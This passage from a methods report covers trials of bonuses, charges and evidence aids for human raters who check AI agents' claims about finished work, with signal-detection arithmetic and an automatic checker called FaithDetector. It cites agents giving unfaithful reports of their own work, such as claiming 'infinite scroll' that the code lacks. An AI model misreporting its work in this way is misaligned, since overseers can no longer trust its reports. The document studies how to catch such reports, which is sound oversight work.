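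The all-or-nothing rule may have weakened the bonus. A person who is right 69% of the time has about a 40% chance of reaching 80% over six ratings, but only about a 9% chance over 36. The scheme therefore favoured people who rated few sentences, which might partly explain why raters slowed down. Paying for each correct verdict would avoid this problem.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested a bonus meant to reduce excessive trust in AI. Their 180 participants classified 30 distorted images and could either accept an AI system's answer or work out their own. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had solved the image themselves. The third also earned 3 pence, plus 6 more for solving an image themselves when the AI system was unsure. Participants in every group could earn at most £1.80.

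Both bonuses were meant to reduce reliance on the AI system, but only the targeted one improved results. People who could earn the bonus on every image pursued it at the expense of accuracy. A detection bonus has a similar fault because it also rewards one kind of response wherever that response pays. Holstein and colleagues' results suggest offering extra money only for claims that an automatic check can't settle. Raters might then take the offer as a sign that a claim is doubtful, so a trial would have to measure false alarms on those claims separately.

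Another pay scheme rewards people for their method instead of their verdicts. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people checked an AI assistant's answers, and researchers promised those in one group £6 if an AI system that imitated their strategy became at least 10 percentage points more accurate. Flagging every answer would be a poor strategy under this scheme.

Holstein and colleagues also cite earlier research by Ho and colleagues, which found that performance pay improves the quality of online workers' output only in tasks where more effort helps. These findings fit the distinction between evidence-limited and effort-limited judgement, but a developer would have to run a trial to learn how a detection bonus affects people who rate completion claims.

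### Running a trial

A trial has to separate the effect of pay from practice, from easier items and from differences between raters. The steps below do this.

1. **Fix the analysis.** Before collecting data, the researchers write down the main outcome (the change in d′), the smallest change that would matter, the rules for excluding raters, and how they will treat "unsure" answers.
2. **Prepare two sets of claims.** Each has equal numbers of matched true and false claims, with labels that don't depend on raters' opinions.
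3. **Measure every rater under the same pay.** This first block shows each rater's starting d′ and c.
4. **Randomise raters to schemes.** The researchers can first group raters by skill, so that each scheme gets a similar mix.
5. **Measure again under the new pay.** Everyone hears the same thing about how common false claims are. Half of the raters on each scheme judge set A first and set B second, and the other half do the reverse.
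6. **Record how raters work.** The software logs the time spent on each claim and every log, file or database record that the rater opens.

Randomisation matters because raters improve with practice. Jain and colleagues' unassisted participants were 67.3% accurate on the difficult sentences in one round and 74.1% accurate in a later round, which used a more experienced group from the same pool. That gain is more than four times the difference the bonus made. A developer who introduced a bonus between those two rounds, with no comparison group, would have wrongly attributed the gain to the bonus.

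Swapping the two sets matters because items vary so much. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the share of people who fixed the hidden defect ranged from 8% on one programming task to 75% on another.

If the developer wants to know what the bonus adds, the comparison group should receive the old payments, not flat pay. A trial of all five schemes needs five large groups, so a smaller first trial could compare just the old payments, the detection bonus and the bonus for cited evidence.

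#### What to record

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how a researcher can measure checking directly. An AI model reviewed short financial briefs in which another model had reported three figures for each of three companies. Each brief contained either no error or one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter. The reviewer's only tool displayed one line of a company's accounts at a time, so a full check took nine lookups, and the server counted how many the reviewer made. The researchers specified their hypotheses in advance. Counting lookups would also work for human raters who request records one at a time.

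Time alone is harder to interpret. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the difference must be time spent on the repair itself. People who fixed the defect also spent a larger share of the task without typing (62% against 43%), which suggests reading or thinking. Typing speed, cursor movement, eye movements and heart rate did not reliably indicate whether people fixed the defect. A trial should therefore record which evidence a rater opened before answering, rather than rely on general activity.

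Asking raters how thoroughly they checked takes little effort and may help. In the same study, people rated themselves more thorough on tasks where they fixed the defect than on tasks where they missed it. The ratings were informative only when the researchers compared each person's ratings with that person's ratings on other tasks, because some people call all their work thorough.

The trial could also include cautious reports. Yang and colleagues suggest presenting the same work with three reports: one that overstates it, one that describes it accurately and one that hedges too much. If raters on a bonus begin to prefer the hedged report to the accurate one, the developer has an early warning that their ratings would encourage pessimistic reporting.

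### How many claims a trial needs

The standard error of d′ for one condition is approximately

√{ H(1 − H) / [N_false × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [N_true × φ(z(F))²] }

N_false and N_true are the numbers of false and true claims rated, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at the given point. In the running example, with 100 claims of each kind, H is 0.60 and F is 0.10 before the bonus. The curve's heights are 0.386 and 0.175, so the standard error is √(0.0161 + 0.0292) = 0.21. After the bonus, H is 0.80 and F is 0.244, and the standard error is 0.20.

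If the two conditions are independent, the standard error of the change is √(0.21² + 0.20²) = 0.29. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors (1.96) in each direction. The standard error of c is half that of d′, which gives these margins:

| Claims rated in each condition | Margin on the change in d′ | Margin on the change in c |
|---|---|---|
| 100 false and 100 true | ±0.57 | ±0.28 |
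| 1,000 false and 1,000 true | ±0.18 | ±0.09 |

In the running example, c falls by 0.58, so even the small trial would almost certainly detect the extra suspicion. It would provide little information about discrimination. An estimated change of zero in d′ would still be compatible with a gain of 0.57, which is nearly the full 0.59 that better checking produces. If raters did improve by 0.59, a trial with 100 claims of each kind would miss the improvement about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 215 claims of each kind per condition, and the same chance of detecting an improvement of 0.25 requires about 1,100.

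Subtracting the change in a comparison group adds uncertainty, because the trial estimates four values of d′ instead of two. The margins grow to about ±0.82 and ±0.26.

The formula also treats every answer as independent, which is wrong when each rater gives many answers, because a suspicious rater stays suspicious from claim to claim. Suppose each condition has its own 20 raters, who each judge 50 claims of each kind, and the correlation between answers by the same rater is 0.05. The standard error then grows by a factor of √(1 + 49 × 0.05), or 1.86, and the margin with 1,000 claims of each kind rises from ±0.18 to about ±0.33.

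The simplest remedy is to calculate the change in d′ for each rater and treat it as one observation. If those changes have a standard deviation of 0.6 and each scheme has 40 raters, the trial can estimate the difference between two schemes to within about ±0.27. Adding raters will usually improve precision more than adding claims per rater.

Claims cause the same problem. If 200 raters all judge the same 20 claims, the trial gives precise estimates for those claims but little evidence about any others. Chen and colleagues analysed 4,551 judgements by AI models on only 19 tasks, so they grouped the judgements by task when calculating uncertainty and repeated the analysis leaving out each task in turn.

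### Reading the results

The rows below assume that raters start with 60% hits and 10% false alarms and that the comparison group doesn't change.

| Result under the new pay | Example | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits rise, false alarms stay flat | 80% and 10%, d′ = 2.12 | Raters check better | Keep the scheme and go on measuring |
| Both rise along one ROC curve | 80% and 24%, d′ = 1.53 | Raters are only more suspicious | Drop the bonus, or charge for false alarms |
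| Both rise, and d′ is higher | 85% and 15%, d′ = 2.07 | Raters check better and doubt more | Keep the reward for checking and add a charge |
| Neither changes | 60% and 10%, d′ = 1.53 | Pay isn't the obstacle, or raters ignored it | Spend the money on access, time or training |

The second result isn't always a reason to drop the bonus, since the raters may have been too trusting before. Chen and colleagues show how to weigh that choice. With more detailed accounts of the assistant's work, the models they tested went from missing 1.4% of errors to missing none, but their false alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. With equal numbers of correct and flawed items, the change is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. In the running example, where 80% of claims are true, the bonus catches 40 more false claims in every 1,000 but flags 115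 more true ones, so the required ratio is about 2.9.

Records of raters' work help show which row applies. If the hit and false-alarm rates both rise but raters open no more logs than before, the raters have probably become more suspicious. If they open many more logs, some of the new hits probably come from finding proof, and the ordinary formula for d′ may understate the improvement. The researchers can then read the reasons raters gave for a sample of flags.

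A result belongs in the second row only if the researchers can show that discrimination stayed the same, and a non-significant change in d′ is not enough to show this. They need to choose the smallest change that matters beforehand, such as 0.25, and then find that the whole confidence interval lies between −0.25 and 0.25. With 1,000 independent claims of each kind, an estimate of zero passes this test because the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.18. With 100 of each kind, the interval is too wide for any estimate to pass. If a small trial produces a lower c and no significant change in d′, the researchers can conclude that the bonus increases suspicion, but they still don't know whether it also improves checking.

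### Aids that add evidence

If pay isn't the obstacle, the developer can make evidence easier to find. Jain and colleagues tested nine versions of their AI fact-checker's output against no assistance. The only version that significantly improved accuracy on the difficult sentences showed search results and selected quotations but withheld the AI's reasoning and verdict. When the AI's verdict was right, this version raised people's accuracy from about 71% to 79%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was about 64%, compared with 61% for people with no help.

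Versions that showed the AI system's reasoning and verdict helped people when the system was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so the net gain was small. In the later round with more experienced raters, the quotations no longer helped, and the version that showed everything, including the system's confidence, lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

An aid can also change how raters decide without changing their accuracy. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) used d′ and c to compare AI systems that recommend an answer with systems that present evidence about a hypothesis. People using the systems that present evidence required about as much evidence as people with no AI assistance. Expertise did not prevent the shifts that a system's design could cause. A trial of an aid therefore needs the same measurements as a trial of a bonus.

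#### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues' automatic checker, FaithDetector, uses the model GPT-6 Astra. It receives an agent's complete report and only the records from before that report. It picks out the claims that the records could confirm or contradict, checks each one against them, and returns a judgement of "faithful" or "unfaithful" with the relevant excerpt and a reason. Its instructions draw on the researchers' eleven kinds of reporting error, so it looks for specific faults, such as a test result from an older version.

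For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims in the report. The table covers 2,356 claims from 409 real reports. The d′ and c values are derived.

| Method | Unfaithful claims flagged | Faithful claims flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 2.2% | 3.13 | 0.44 |
| Same model, simple question | 59.7% | 4.2% | 1.98 | 0.74 |

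FaithDetector caught more unfaithful claims and raised fewer false alarms, so it didn't do better just by flagging more claims. In one report, an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this mismatch, which the simple question missed. The published precision figures imply that about 21% of the claims were unfaithful, so FaithDetector missed about 63 of them and wrongly flagged about 42 faithful ones. The simple question missed about 195 and wrongly flagged about 78.

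These figures may overstate the detector's accuracy. The researchers who wrote its list of faults also labelled the claims, and they acknowledge that their labels may share the detector's errors. They left out claims they could not settle from the records, which are the ones where raters most need help. The comparison also doesn't show whether the list of faults or some other part of the procedure caused the difference. If only 5% of claims were unfaithful, about a third of the detector's flags would be wrong even with the same hit and false-alarm rates.

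Nobody has yet tested whether FaithDetector improves people's decisions. Jain and colleagues' results suggest showing raters the excerpts and hiding the verdict at first, since a rater who copied the detector would repeat its misses. A developer could test this with four groups: no help, the excerpts alone, a bonus alone, and both together. If the excerpts raise d′ and the bonus raises only false alarms, the developer would have reason to spend money on the excerpts rather than the bonus.

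### Failures in everyday use

A scheme that works in a trial can fail later, because raters, agents and the people who audit them all change.

Once pay depends on planted test items, raters have a reason to look for them. If they learn to recognise these items, the measured hit rate can rise while real performance falls. If the logs show that raters open twice as many records for test items as for ordinary claims of the same length and type, they can probably tell the two apart. The developer can also ask raters to guess which of a few recent claims were tests, and replace the items if the raters do better than chance.

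**The test items have a different base rate.** This can undo even a well-balanced scheme. Suppose 20% of ordinary claims are false, half of the test items are false, and only test items affect pay. A rater who can't tell test items from ordinary claims, but knows that half of the test items are false, earns the most by judging every claim as if half of all claims were false. With the bonus and the 16-cent charge, such a rater would catch 88% of false claims and flag 35% of true ones, instead of the intended 60% and 10%.

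The developer can correct for this by multiplying both payments on true test items by four, because the odds of a true claim are 4 to 1 in ordinary work but 1 to 1 in the test. Accepting a true test item then earns 44 cents, wrongly flagging one costs 64 cents, and the best limit returns to 35%.

Feedback can produce a similar bias without any payment. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes a field experiment on whether changing the share of positive cases among feedback items shifts people's decisions on ordinary items. It warns that labellers who all see the same share may make the same mistakes, which a majority vote would not remove.

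**Auditors share the raters' errors.** Suppose that auditors label 20 out of 100 false claims as true because they rely on a weak test that also fools the raters. Raters who catch 60 of the other 80 will have a measured hit rate of 75%, but their true hit rate is 60%. If raters are charged for false alarms, a rater who correctly flags one of the 20 will also lose money. The developer should let raters appeal charges, and should have someone with better access, such as direct use of the airline's database, recheck a sample of the claims that both raters and auditors accepted.

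Raters can quickly become less suspicious when nothing goes wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. These counts are small and come from only a few people. The tasks also differed, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. A rater's criterion may therefore depend on the last few claims as well as on the pay.

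Slower drift can follow as agents learn to make fewer false claims and raters adjust to the new base rate. A developer who scores about 100 false and 100 true test items every month, across many raters, can detect a change in c of roughly 0.3, or a somewhat larger one after allowing for correlation between answers from the same rater. Detecting a change in d′ takes several months of pooled results, so a fall in discrimination will show up later than an equally large change in c.
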